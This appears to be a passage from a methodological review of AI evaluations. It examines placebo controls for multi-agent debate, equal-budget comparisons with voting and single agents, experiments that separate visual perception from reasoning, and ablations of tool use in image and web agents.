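Debate scored 17 points higher than a vote with nearly the same budget. The agents may have pooled their evidence, but debate also gives each agent more turns and a longer prompt, and either of these might lead it to abandon the decoy.

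A placebo separates these explanations. It replaces part of a system with something that has the same form and uses about as much compute but carries no useful content. In this experiment, the harness replaced each message from another agent with one about a different puzzle, trimmed or repeated to the same length. Agents still had several rounds and long prompts, but no relevant facts from their peers. If agents had scored well above the placebo when they received real messages, the likely cause would have been the content of those messages, because both conditions included the extra turns and longer prompts.

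Instead, the placebo scored higher than debate, so debate's lead over the vote is not evidence that the agents shared what they knew. The placebo score was also almost exactly the 25% expected from random guessing. The irrelevant messages probably just made the agents change their answers. When an agent and all four of its peers had named the decoy, the agent abandoned it 63% of the time after placebo messages but only 4% after real ones.

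The real messages failed because they rarely gave the group all the evidence. In 94% of puzzles, at least one agent left out some of its private facts. We can therefore conclude little from the experiment about agents that share their evidence reliably. The placebo was also imperfect. It used 48% more tokens than real debate, and its irrelevant messages could still suggest an answer because the same four candidate names appeared in every puzzle. The simplest remedy would be to give all the facts to one call, which solved nearly every puzzle using about a thirtieth of the tokens.

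Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, used a similar placebo with teams of ten agents, built from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They added a control in which each agent received the same request to revise its answer but saw no messages from peers. This matters because the request alone might prompt an agent to catch an error. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone and was no more accurate. In the worst case, the correct answer was among the team's answers but lost the final vote on 32% of questions.

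### The case for debate and mixture-of-agents

The strongest contrary result comes from Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (May 2026). They point out that earlier comparisons often tested debate in a single standard arrangement, such as three agents and two rounds, which could lose to a vote even if a better arrangement would win. They therefore tested 34 configurations, varying the numbers of agents, rounds and samples, to find the most accurate one at each level of compute.

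Their main tests used Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. Besides debate, they tested mixture-of-agents, in which several calls answer the question, one or more further layers of calls read those answers and write new ones, and a final call combines the results. The same model filled every role. With up to about 20 times the compute of a single answer, the best scores were:

| Method | Best configuration | Accuracy |
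|---|---|---|
| One answer | One call | 64.3% |
| Self-consistency | Vote over 10 answers | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 answers per layer, 4 layers | 71.4% |

At comparable compute, debate scored 1.3 points higher than self-consistency, and mixture-of-agents scored 2.7 points higher. Self-consistency was a strong baseline because voting had levelled off at around ten answers, so more samples would probably not have helped. A plausible reason for the gains is that a vote can only return the most common answer, whereas a call that reads all the answers can choose a rare one with better reasoning. Wunderlich and colleagues found the largest benefits from extra compute on hard questions, where the most common answer is most often wrong. One elaborate method, self-refinement, scored below a single answer, as Mirzaei's results might suggest.

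With 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a 1.3-point lead could easily be luck, though a 2.7-point lead is less likely to be. Each method's best score is also the highest from several configurations tested on the same questions. Debate and mixture-of-agents have two settings to vary and self-consistency has one, which gives the multi-agent methods more chances at a lucky high score. Testing the winning configurations on new questions would remove that advantage.

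Sajjadi Mohammadabadi got the opposite result for mixture-of-agents on the same benchmark, where it scored 7.2 points below a vote with equal tokens. That test used the 8B version of Llama 3.1, but model size alone probably doesn't explain the conflict, because Wunderlich and colleagues report the same general trend with the 8B model as with the 70B. The studies also differed in how they arranged the agents and measured compute.

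### Equal thinking tokens

Many newer models reason at length before answering, so a single call can use a large budget without any vote. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one long call with five multi-agent designs under the same cap on thinking tokens. The questions required several linked facts, and the models were Qwen3-30B, a 70B DeepSeek model, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

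With a cap of 1,000 thinking tokens, the single call averaged 41.8%, while debate, the best multi-agent design, averaged 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens the scores were nearly equal, with 42.6% for the single call and 42.3% for the best design, a team of agents with different roles. Debate scored clearly higher than the single call only at 100 tokens (37.0% versus 29.0%), when the models could do very little reasoning.

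In one exception to the averages, debate beat the single call by 44.8% to 41.2%, using Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set of questions with a 2,000-token cap. Tran and Kiela then added a short instruction telling the single agent to list ambiguities and compare interpretations before answering, and its score rose to 44.9%. Without this second test, the original gap might have been counted as a benefit of debate.

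A system can use far fewer tokens than its cap allows. Under the 1,000-token cap, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer than 300 tokens of visible thinking per question as a single agent and roughly 500 as a team working in sequence. This difference strengthens the single agent's result when it ties or wins, but when the team wins, its extra thinking could be the reason.

Tran and Kiela also looked for conditions in which a team should beat a single agent. In theory, a single agent that sees the whole context has at least as much information as agents that pass on summaries, but a real model can lose track of important details in a messy context. They tested this with Qwen3-30B by replacing random parts of the context with meaningless tokens. The single agent was ahead when 30% was replaced, but the sequential team was clearly better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences, which is more realistic,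 narrowed the single agent's lead but didn't reverse it.

### Tasks with tools

Teams gain the most on tasks where agents collect information. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested a single agent and four team designs with nine models on six benchmarks that require tools. It was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. Across 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, the average effect of using a team was close to zero, but the effect varied greatly.

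On financial analysis, a team led by a coordinator reached 63.1% accuracy, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could study company filings while another read regulatory news and a third assessed business operations. On PlanCraft, a test of making objects in Minecraft, every team design did worse than the single agent. The worst scored 17.0%, compared with the single agent's 56.8%, a relative loss of 70%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three steps. A team would assign one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory.

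Kim and colleagues suggest that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This is best read as a rule of thumb, because one team design slightly improved on a single agent that already scored 62.9% on a benchmark of office tasks. Two of the benchmarks also had only 20 tasks per combination, too few to measure small effects.

Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps by giving the single agent more steps to make up for having no teammates. They also describe total tokens as matched, but they measured the teams using 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent. The single agent also got only one run, with no vote or other way to combine several attempts. The finance gain is too large to ignore, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of it came from coordination.

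In one of the designs, the "independent" team, agents worked without communicating and the harness simply joined their outputs. On the finance tasks, this team gained 57% over the single agent, compared with 80.8% for the coordinated team, so it achieved about 70% of the coordinated team's improvement. It used an average of 1.6 times the single agent's tokens across the benchmarks.

### Why the results disagree

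The studies used the phrase "equal budget" for quite different arrangements.

| Study | What was equal | Opponent | Result for the team or debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues | Number of answers | Vote | Level, or 2.3 points lower |
| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, MMLU-Pro | Total tokens | Vote | 1.5 points lower, within chance |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Estimated running time | Vote | 1.3 to 2.7 points higher |
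| Tran and Kiela | Cap on thinking tokens | One long call | Mostly level or lower |
| Dylan and colleagues | Calls in the prompt search | One agent | 1.5 points higher, within chance |
| Kim and colleagues | Maximum steps | One agent | 70% lower to 80.8% higher, in relative terms |

The result can depend on which resource the budget measures. In the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, debate and the vote wrote the same number of answers, but debate took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times the total tokens. Much of debate's token use is rereading, which computers do faster than writing because they can process many input tokens at once. Measuring time therefore favours debate more than counting total tokens does. This may explain part of the positive result from Wunderlich and colleagues, who estimated running time from the arithmetic and memory transfers each method needs. Time may be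 the right measure for someone who runs a model on their own hardware, but for someone who pays per token, a method that rereads everything has to improve results enough to justify a larger bill.

Weak baselines also make teams look better. Kim and colleagues compared teams with one run of a single agent, and Tran and Kiela compared them with one call. The other three studies of debate in this group compared them with votes. A method's inventors can choose a weak baseline without meaning to. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that one automatically designed multi-agent system was 8.9 points ahead of the baselines in its inventors' paper but 2.4 points behind those in a later audit.

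The remaining difference is whether the agents had different information. On exam questions, they all read the same text, and discussion could only help them reason about it. On the finance tasks, agents with search tools could find different documents. On PlanCraft, they all saw the same situation, and splitting the work mostly added messages. The direction of these results fits the theory that communication is most useful when agents have different information, although in the hidden-profile experiment, having different information was not enough by itself.

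A fair test on the finance tasks would need a baseline other than voting, because long written analyses never match word for word. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends drawing several independent answers and adding one call that reads them all and writes the final version, using the same total tokens as the team. The independent team in the study by Kim and colleagues comes close, but it joined the answers without weighing them against each other and used fewer tokens than the coordinated team.

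## Experiments that separate perception from reasoning

Many well-known reasoning tests consist of pictures, so a low score may reflect poor vision rather than poor reasoning. Giving two systems the same number of calls does not separate these causes. Researchers try to separate them by having a perception module describe the picture and a model reason from the description. They then improve, damage or replace one of the two while leaving the other unchanged.

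### Two opposite mistakes

When a model has no separate perception module, its mistakes in reading an image can look like mistakes in reasoning. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, such as removing the top and bottom objects. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles when the grids were given as text, with a digit for each colour, but 5.6% when the same grids were given as images. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 60.2% to 5.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 66.0% to 4.2%. People, who saw images, solved 73%.

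Beger and colleagues also asked each model to state its rule. In image mode, a substantial share of the rules were right even though the finished grids were mostly wrong, so the image scores alone understate the models' ability to find abstract rules. The models often misjudged the size of the grid. When o3 could use Python to analyse the image with ordinary software, it reached 29.2%.

Adding a perception module makes the opposite mistake possible, because the module may do part of the reasoning while the model gets the credit. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, limits systems on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Its perception code works out that an icon in the player's inventory matches the goal symbol after a 90° rotation and a change of size. Finding that match is arguably part of the puzzle, so a model that is given the match has less to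 work out. The line between perception and reasoning is partly a convention, so every experiment that separates them needs a rule about what the module may report.

### Describing each image on its own

In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had the perception module describe each image without access to the others. Its descriptions therefore could not include patterns that span several images, and the reasoning stage had to find them.

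One benchmark was Mini-ARC, which uses smaller and simpler grid puzzles. A puzzle with three example pairs contains seven images: three "before" grids, three "after" grids and the new grid to transform. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, describes each image in a separate call, with a prompt to focus on things people notice at once, such as objects, colours and shapes. In an eighth call, the model receives all seven images and their descriptions, infers the rule and produces the answer. The baseline is a single call with only the seven images.

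The other two benchmarks are classification tasks. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver sees one set of line drawings that share a concept and another set that lack it, then decides which set a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, the solver sees groups of objects and whether each group makes a board light up, then classifies a new group as lighting the board, not lighting it, or undetermined.

| Benchmark | Model | One call | Descriptions, then reasoning |
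|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

The gains are similar in size, but the ACRE result is hard to interpret. If the score counts single questions, each with three possible answers, random guessing would get about a third right, and the descriptions would have raised LLaVA-1.5, an early open model, only to that level.

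### Whether better perception explains the whole gain

Wang and colleagues credit these gains "solely" to better perception. They reason that both sides of the comparison use the same model and that the descriptions don't make the rule easier to find.

However, the split pipeline also makes more calls, with eight for the Mini-ARC puzzle above compared with one in the baseline. The model also writes much more text before it answers, which can improve its answers by itself.

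The prompts also add human guidance. Describing each image separately stops information from passing between the images of one puzzle, but the researchers wrote a prompt for each benchmark knowing what its puzzles were like. If most of the rules concern objects, colours and shapes, an instruction to list objects, colours and shapes narrows the search for the rule. Wang and colleagues count this guidance as part of perception, because people bring the same habits to the puzzles without being told. That definition is reasonable, but it means the researchers supplied some of the improved perception through their prompts.

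Wang and colleagues report none of the three controls that would settle most of this. The first is a vote over eight answers, each produced by a single call without descriptions, to match the number of calls. The second is a placebo in which the model writes equally long descriptions of irrelevant features, such as the thickness of the grid lines. The third is a single call whose prompt contains the same advice about what to look for.

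The vote could matter a lot on Bongard-LOGO, where each drawing belongs to one of two sets. If GPT-4o had the same 62% chance of being right on every question, a vote over seven answers would score 75%, slightly more than the 73% GPT-4o scored with descriptions. Its chances surely vary from question to question, which would shrink the gain, but only running the test would show by how much. A vote seems less likely to explain the result on Mini-ARC, because a model that is right 8% of the time will seldom have the correct grid as its most common answer.

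### Swapping the describer

Wang and colleagues have stronger evidence from a second experiment, on ACRE. They kept LLaVA-1.5 as the reasoner but had GPT-4o write the descriptions, and the score rose from 34.5% to 82.5%. Both pipelines have the same stages and number of calls, so extra calls cannot explain the 48-point difference, which almost certainly comes from the content of the descriptions.

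GPT-4o scored 93% when it answered in a single call. LLaVA-1.5 came within 10.5 points of that when it reasoned over GPT-4o's descriptions, so Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the difference between the two models lies in perception. Two further combinations would test this. If GPT-4o scored higher than 93% when reasoning over its own descriptions, the gap due to reasoning would be larger than 10.5 points. Having GPT-4o reason over LLaVA-1.5's descriptions would show whether better reasoning can make up for poor descriptions.

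The swap also covers only ACRE, so it provides no direct evidence about grid puzzles, the ones that AI companies cite as tests of general reasoning.

### Sorting the errors by hand

To find out what went wrong in individual cases, Wang and colleagues read the models' written reasoning on 50 tasks each from Mini-ARC and ACRE and 100 from Bongard-LOGO. They divided each solution into four steps: perceiving the examples, inferring the rule, perceiving the new image, and applying the rule. The table combines the two perception steps and the two reasoning steps.

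| Benchmark and setup | Perception errors | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, one call | 39 | 5 |
| Mini-ARC, with descriptions | 24 | 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO, one call | 32 | 6 |
| Bongard-LOGO, with descriptions | 13 | 14 |
| ACRE, one call | 32 | 6 |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5's descriptions | 25 | 7 |
| ACRE, GPT-4o's descriptions | 0 | 9 |

Wang and colleagues attribute about 80% of failures to perception. Their counting method tends to raise that share because it assigns each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. If a model misreads a grid and would also have failed to find the rule, the failure counts only as a perception failure.

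The changes between rows give a rough idea of how often a perception error hid a reasoning error. On Mini-ARC, descriptions removed 15 perception errors, but the total fell by only seven because reasoning errors rose by eight. On Bongard-LOGO, 19 perception errors disappeared and the total fell by 11. So in about half of the cases where perception was repaired, the model probably then failed at reasoning. On ACRE, however, replacing LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with GPT-4o's removed 25 perception errors and cut the total by 23, so vision was nearly the whole problem on that benchmark.

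### A related test with newer models

GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 were already old when this study appeared in December 2025, so its figures may not hold for later models. The closest counterpart from 2026 is *Perception or Reasoning?* by Yang, Chen and colleagues. They tested four open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on 17 visual benchmarks and used two much stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-Luna, as helpers.

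The method starts from the questions that an open model got wrong. To test perception, a helper describes the image without seeing the question, and the open model tries again with that description. To test reasoning, the open model describes the image without seeing the question, and a helper answers from that description. A failure counts as a reasoning failure only if the helper can also answer from the original image, which excludes questions that are too hard for the helper.

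Averaged over the benchmarks, better descriptions recovered between 43% and 48% of failures, depending on the open model, and better reasoning recovered between 33% and 43%. These shares overlap because either kind of help can fix the same failure. Which kind recovered more varied by benchmark and model, and was not predictable from the benchmark's name. On MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning with images, better descriptions recovered more failures than better reasoning for all four models. On the general benchmark MME, better reasoning recovered more for both Qwen models, while better descriptions recovered far more for Gemma-3-27B.

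Retries probably inflate both figures. The perception test counts a failure as recovered if any of up to four attempts succeeds, because the open model answers with and without the image for each of two helpers. The reasoning test allows two attempts. Many of the questions are multiple choice, and four independent blind guesses among four options would include the right one 68% of the time, compared with 44% for two. The models were not guessing blindly, but Yang and colleagues did not run a control with the same number of retries and no new description, so the extra attempts could explain perception's slight overall lead over reasoning.

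### Perfect perception, then measured damage

Researchers can also remove vision from the test by giving the model a correct description of the scene. Any failures that remain must have a cause other than vision.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège et al., 2026) removed visual perception from the task by presenting 1,600 new grid puzzles as rows of digits. The models still made many reasoning errors. The best open-weight model tested produced 63.5% of the answer grids correctly. Each puzzle had ten new grids to transform, and even the best model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of puzzles.

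However, presenting the grids as text changes the puzzles somewhat. A model reading rows of digits has to work out which cells touch vertically, whereas people looking at the grid can see this directly. The digits can also supply clues that the picture lacks. Beger and colleagues describe a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked shapes partly by the number that stood for their colour. That rule fitted the examples, but nobody could have found it by looking at the colours.

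*PRISM* (Lim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) took the approach further by adding controlled amounts of error. In its benchmark, an agent carries out household tasks in simulated apartments, such as switching on a lamp and bringing a pillow to a desk chair. At each step, the simulator gives the agent a correct list of the objects in view. With these lists, seven models completed between 53.7% and 82.3% of 300 tasks, a spread that differences in vision cannot explain.

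The researchers then degraded the object lists given to GPT-5.2 on a subset of the tasks. In two conditions they deleted objects at random. In another, a real vision model labelled the types of object it recognised in the scene.

| Object list | Success rate | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 74% | 113,100 |
| 20% of objects dropped | 72% | 108,200 |
| 40% of objects dropped | 64% | 126,600 |
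| Real vision model | 62% | 211,800 |

Lim and colleagues report that the subset has 45 tasks, so each task is worth about two points. The difference between 64% and 62% is therefore a single task, which is too little to show that the agent did worse with the vision model than with 40% of objects missing. The token counts are more informative, because the agent used two-thirds more tokens with the vision model, which suggests that it wandered and backtracked much more.

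Systematic errors can do this kind of damage because they repeat. If an agent looks at a room three times and each look independently drops 40% of objects, the chance of missing the refrigerator every time is 0.4³, or about 6%. A vision model that does not recognise that refrigerator may miss it on every look. Lim and colleagues also report that the vision model's mistakes tended to fall on objects that the task required, whereas random deletion affects needed and unneeded objects equally. Researchers who simulate poor vision with random noise may therefore underestimate how much it harms performance.

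Even the 62% makes the vision model look better than it is. When the model named a type of object, the harness treated every visible object of that type as correctly identified. The agent also had a complete, accurate list of each room's contents, so it could go to the right room after failing to see something. A system that had to identify each object and build that list from images would probably do worse.

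### Changing the size of each part

If perception and reasoning run on separate models, researchers can also shrink one and leave the other at full size. Endo and Yeung-Levy (2025) did this in *Downscaling Intelligence*, using models from 8 billion parameters down to 0.6 billion. A separate model, which stayed the same throughout, turned each question into an instruction about what to observe, so the perception module never received the question. For example, "What is the value of the smallest bar?" became an instruction to report the heights and values of all the bars. The reasoner then answered from the perception module's description, without access to the image.

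Shrinking the perception module from 8 billion to 0.6 billion parameters lowered accuracy by 15 points on tasks like those in its training data and by 7 points on MMStar, a separate benchmark. Even on questions meant to test logical reasoning, this lowered accuracy about as much as shrinking the reasoner did, or more. The exception was mathematics, where the size of the perception module made little difference. An earlier version of this two-stage design paired a small perception module with a very large reasoner, on the assumption that perception depends much less on size than reasoning does. These results suggest that the assumption was wrong for small models.

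In *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline, RAPID, to make the reasoner easy to replace. They trained vision-language models of several sizes to write useful descriptions, then passed the descriptions to Qwen3-8B, a text-only model that reasons at length. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks of mathematical, scientific and logical questions with images.

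| Vision-language model | Answering alone | RAPID with Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 34.6% | 49.2% |
| 7 billion | 42.0% | 53.2% |
| 32 billion | 52.2% | 55.9% |

Without any of the special training, the 7-billion-parameter vision-language model improved from 42.0% to 47.5% when Qwen3-8B took over the reasoning. Its perception had not changed, so the gain came from the stronger reasoner rather than from the cause Wang and colleagues propose.

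Extra attempts are unlikely to be the main reason for the gain from adding Qwen3-8B. After training in solving problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 45.9% in a single call. Drawing eight answers and having another model pick the best raised the score to 47.8%, while sending the model's output to Qwen3-8B raised it to 50.5%. However, the comparison does not match token counts, and Qwen3-8B writes long chains of reasoning, so the extra tokens may explain some of the gain.

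RAPID is less useful for isolating perception, because its perception module does some of the reasoning by design. It passes on a tentative solution to the problem along with a description. During training, Gou and colleagues rewarded a description whenever the reasoner reached the right answer from it. The module increasingly wrote out solutions instead of descriptions, so they added a penalty for rewarded texts that described nothing. When a larger perception module scores higher in this pipeline, the cause may be better perception or more accurate tentative solutions.

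The four split pipelines thus drew the boundary in different places:

| Study | What the describer receives | What the reasoner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One image and general advice | All images and descriptions |
| Yang and colleagues, reasoning test | The image | A description |
| Endo and Yeung-Levy | The image and what to observe | A description |
| Gou and colleagues | The image and the question | A description and a tentative solution |

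A describer that knows more about the question can select more relevant details, but choosing those details is part of solving the problem. Scores from pipelines that tell the describer different amounts about the question therefore don't measure the same ability.

### What a description leaves out

A split pipeline can also make a model look worse than it is, because words do not capture everything in a picture. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that text preserves what is easy to say, such as the names of objects and their rough layout, but loses exact geometry, connections between regions and fine strokes. For example, an ordinary description of a drawing may leave out whether two lines cross, even when this is obvious in the drawing. If two different pictures lead to the same description, no amount of reasoning from that description can determine the answer to a question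 on which the pictures differ.

In an example from Endo and Yeung-Levy's own pipeline, the question was how many people in a photograph were playing guitar. There were three, but the description included two guitarists and a third musician "also playing an instrument". The reasoner answered two, which followed from the description.

The objection is weaker for grid puzzles. A five-by-five grid of coloured cells can be fully specified by 25 digits, and Gao and colleagues themselves rate the grids of ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, as easy to put into words. A describer can still misread a cell, but that is a perception error, not a limit of language. The objection is stronger for the line drawings in Bongard-LOGO, where the exact shape of a curve may matter. Wang and colleagues' design partly addresses this, because the reasoner still has the images and can check them for details that the descriptions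 omit.

Yang and colleagues had each open model answer questions from the image, then answer them again from its own description of the image, written without knowledge of the question. Average accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 3.4 points, depending on the model, so the descriptions evidently kept most of the visual information that these models could use on these benchmarks. The result may not extend to the strongest models, which presumably get more information from images and so would lose more when they have only a description. It also may not extend to benchmarks whose images are hard to describe in words.

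Information lost in the description pushes scores down, so a pipeline that improves when the reasoner sees only text has done so despite that loss. A drop could come from either the description or the reasoning. Endo and Yeung-Levy tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model that scored 76.8% on familiar types of task when it answered directly. The score fell to 69.4% when they used it only as a describer and had a larger 4-billion-parameter model do the reasoning. The same arrangement reached 85.3% after they trained the describer to write out relevant details and let the reasoner work step by step. Both changes contributed to the gain, but the initial drop did not prove that the larger model reasoned worse.

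## Experiments that remove or replace parts of the pipeline

An ablation is an experiment that removes or disables one part of a system and measures the change. If an agent's score falls by ten points without its code interpreter, the interpreter doesn't necessarily account for ten points and the model for the rest. Removing the interpreter may disrupt the remaining parts and exaggerate its importance, or another part may perform the same function and make the interpreter look useless.

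### Two image agents with and without tools

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, studied Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two open agents that answer questions about images. Both can write and run code to crop an image, enlarge it or do a calculation. The researchers compared five settings:

- the agent as released, with its tools
- the same agent with a prompt that forbids code
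- a separate model from the same family, trained on data from the same source but without any tool calls
- the agent's tool calls with an empty placeholder in place of each result
- the results without the calls that produced them

Tools gave no consistent advantage across 15 benchmarks of photographs, text in images, charts and mathematics. DeepEyesV2 scored higher with tools on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts (88.1% versus 83.3% without them), but lower on the mathematics benchmark WeMath (37.8% versus 43.1%).

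Guo and colleagues then compared which tasks each setting solved. Of the tasks that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved in at least one of the two tool-free settings (the agent with code forbidden or the separate model). For Thyme, the share was 96.0%. In one case, an agent asked to name the material of a glove in a photograph wrote code that reloaded and displayed the same photograph, then answered. A model without tools answered correctly on its first try.

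### Why solved sets say more than averages

Suppose an agent solves 70 of 100 tasks with tools and 70 without them. It may have solved the same 70 tasks both times, so that the tools changed no outcomes. But the averages would also be equal if it solved only 40 of the same tasks both times, with the tools making 30 tasks solvable and causing the agent to fail 30 others.

DeepEyesV2 falls between these extremes. On tasks where it called a tool, Guo and colleagues compared its answers with those it gave when code was forbidden:

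| Outcome | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Right both ways | 52.3% |
| Wrong both ways | 29.0% |
| Right only with tools | 9.3% |
| Right only without tools | 9.4% |

The average changed by a tenth of a point, although nearly one answer in five switched between right and wrong. Some of those switches are ordinary variation, since two runs of an agent with the same setup also differ on some tasks. Comparing two runs with tools on would show how many switches to expect from ordinary variation.

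The headline figures of 93.2% and 96.0% also somewhat favor the tool-free side, which gets two attempts to the tool-using agent's one, because a task counts as solvable without tools if either of two models solved it. The paper's counts for each benchmark allow a stricter comparison that uses only the same agent with code forbidden, and the overlap is then about 85% for DeepEyesV2 and 91% for Thyme.

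Thyme's figure is also weak evidence because Thyme rarely called a tool. Guo and colleagues found only 804 runs with a tool call, while Thyme solved about 16,900 tasks, so at least 95% of its successes involved no tool call. This almost guaranteed a large overlap. DeepEyesV2 called a tool on nearly every task, so its result is much better evidence about tools.

Forbidding code also puts a model in conditions it wasn't trained for, which can itself lower its score. On MathVerse, a set of problems with diagrams, Thyme's score fell from 47.3% to 41.6% when it could not write code. That is a net loss of more than 200 problems, but Thyme had called a tool on only 123 problems across all six reasoning benchmarks. The unfamiliar instruction therefore almost certainly caused some of the loss.

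The separate model avoids this problem because it never learned to rely on tools. But it was trained on examples that a larger model had rewritten and the researchers had filtered, so it could be better or worse for reasons unrelated to tools. Also, removing a part from a finished system measures how much that system depends on the part, while training again without it tests whether a system needs the part at all.

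A model's reliance on tools can be low overall but higher on particular benchmarks. On MathVision, a set of competition problems with images, 25.7% of DeepEyesV2's successes were on tasks that went unsolved in both tool-free settings. On OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, the figure was 0.7%.

### Half of a tool call

The settings with blanked results work like the placebo messages in the debate experiment, since they keep the form of tool use but remove the content. Blanking the results lowered DeepEyesV2's score by at most 4.2 points on any benchmark, so its performance depended little on the content.

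| DeepEyesV2 setting | ChartQA | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| Tools on | 88.1% | 52.2% |
| Calls kept, results blanked | 87.1% | 48.0% |
| Results kept, calls removed | 80.2% | 40.2% |
| Code forbidden | 83.3% | 48.6% |

On ChartQA, DeepEyesV2 did almost as well when its code returned blank results as when it returned real ones, and clearly better than when code was forbidden. A plausible reason is that writing the code made the model spell out which numbers it needed, which helped even without results. An evaluator who compared only real results with code forbidden would have credited the code interpreter with a 4.8-point gain, but most of that gain remained when the interpreter returned nothing.

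The setting with results but no calls did worse than no tools at all, presumably because an output makes little sense without the request that produced it. It therefore provides little evidence about the value of the results. The blanked setting is also imperfect, because Guo and colleagues edited runs that the agent had already completed. In a run with several calls, the later code could still reflect what the agent had learned from earlier results.

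### The tool-use tax

A useful tool can still lower the score, because the model has to follow a protocol to use it. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, call this loss the tool-use tax. They added distracting sentences to school word problems from GSM8K, then built a calculator agent one step at a time.

| Setting | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
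| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Tool-style prompt, no tools | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| Tool calls with useless replies | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| Working calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |

Each row changes one thing from the row above, so the differences add up to the whole gap. For GPT-4.1-mini, the prompt format lowered the score by 4.0 points, the tool-calling protocol lowered it by 37.9, and running the calculator raised it by 27.8, for a net loss of 14.1 points.

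The two large numbers depend heavily on the third row, where the calculator returns nothing useful. The model then lacks a result that it has stopped working out for itself, and the useless replies may also confuse it. The more harm these replies do, the larger the apparent overhead and the apparent gain from execution. The sum of the two numbers avoids this problem because it compares the second row directly with the fourth. By that measure, calling a working calculator lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by 10.2 points and Qwen3-32B's by 2.8. Most of Qwen3-32B's total loss of 15.6 points came from the prompt format, although Zhang and colleagues identify the protocol as the main cause for all three models.

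On the original questions, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2% by ordinary reasoning and 75.4% with the calculator, so the distracting sentences were not the main problem either. Even when the researchers made the calculator return the correct final answer, the model reached only 82.2% on the full set.

Part of the accuracy gap between the agent and ordinary reasoning comes from this particular harness. Many failures occurred because agents stopped before finishing the calculation, so Zhang and colleagues added a small trained component that could prompt the agent to continue. It raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.6% to 69.1% on a held-out set of questions, and an added step for checking its work raised the score to 74.9%. This closed about three-quarters of the gap. With GPT-4.1-mini, whose gap was smaller, the same approach closed only about 5%.

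Zhang and colleagues also took the tasks that an agent solved with a working tool but failed when the tool returned useless replies, and measured how many the model could solve by ordinary reasoning. On the word problems, GPT-4.1-mini could solve 95.4% of these tasks. This is weak evidence that the calculator was redundant, because the model solved 90.7% of all the word problems by ordinary reasoning. A high percentage was therefore likely whatever the calculator did.

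On HotpotQA, which requires facts from several passages, GPT-4.1-mini solved 87.1% of all questions by ordinary reasoning, but only 56.1% of those the agent needed working tools to solve. The tools, which included search within the passages, helped mainly where the model was weak. The agent needed them on only 57 questions, so the effect on the average was small, and the agent still scored slightly below ordinary reasoning overall.

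### Tasks where tools matter a great deal

Web tasks are a better test of what a tool can add than school arithmetic, which the models can already do. In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested five models on WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on copies of shopping, forum, map and other websites. Without tools, an agent has to click and type its way through the pages, but a good tool can replace a long series of clicks with one request.

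The researchers tried three harnesses, each with tools from a different source. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when the tools became available.

| Model using the tools | Written by human developers | Written by GPT-5-mini | Written by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +13.4 | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | +19.6 | −0.2 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | +12.4 | +4.2 | +2.1 |
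| Grok-4.1-Fast-Reasoning | +16.5 | +2.1 | −2.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3.1 | +14.6 | +4.9 | −0.7 |

The human-written tools raised every model's score by at least 12 points. They connect directly to the websites' own software and cover most of what the sites can do. They also made the agents more expensive to run, because each site had 437 tools on average and the agent had to search among them. The agents with and without these tools therefore did not have equal budgets, but extra tokens alone seem unlikely to explain gains this large for all five models.

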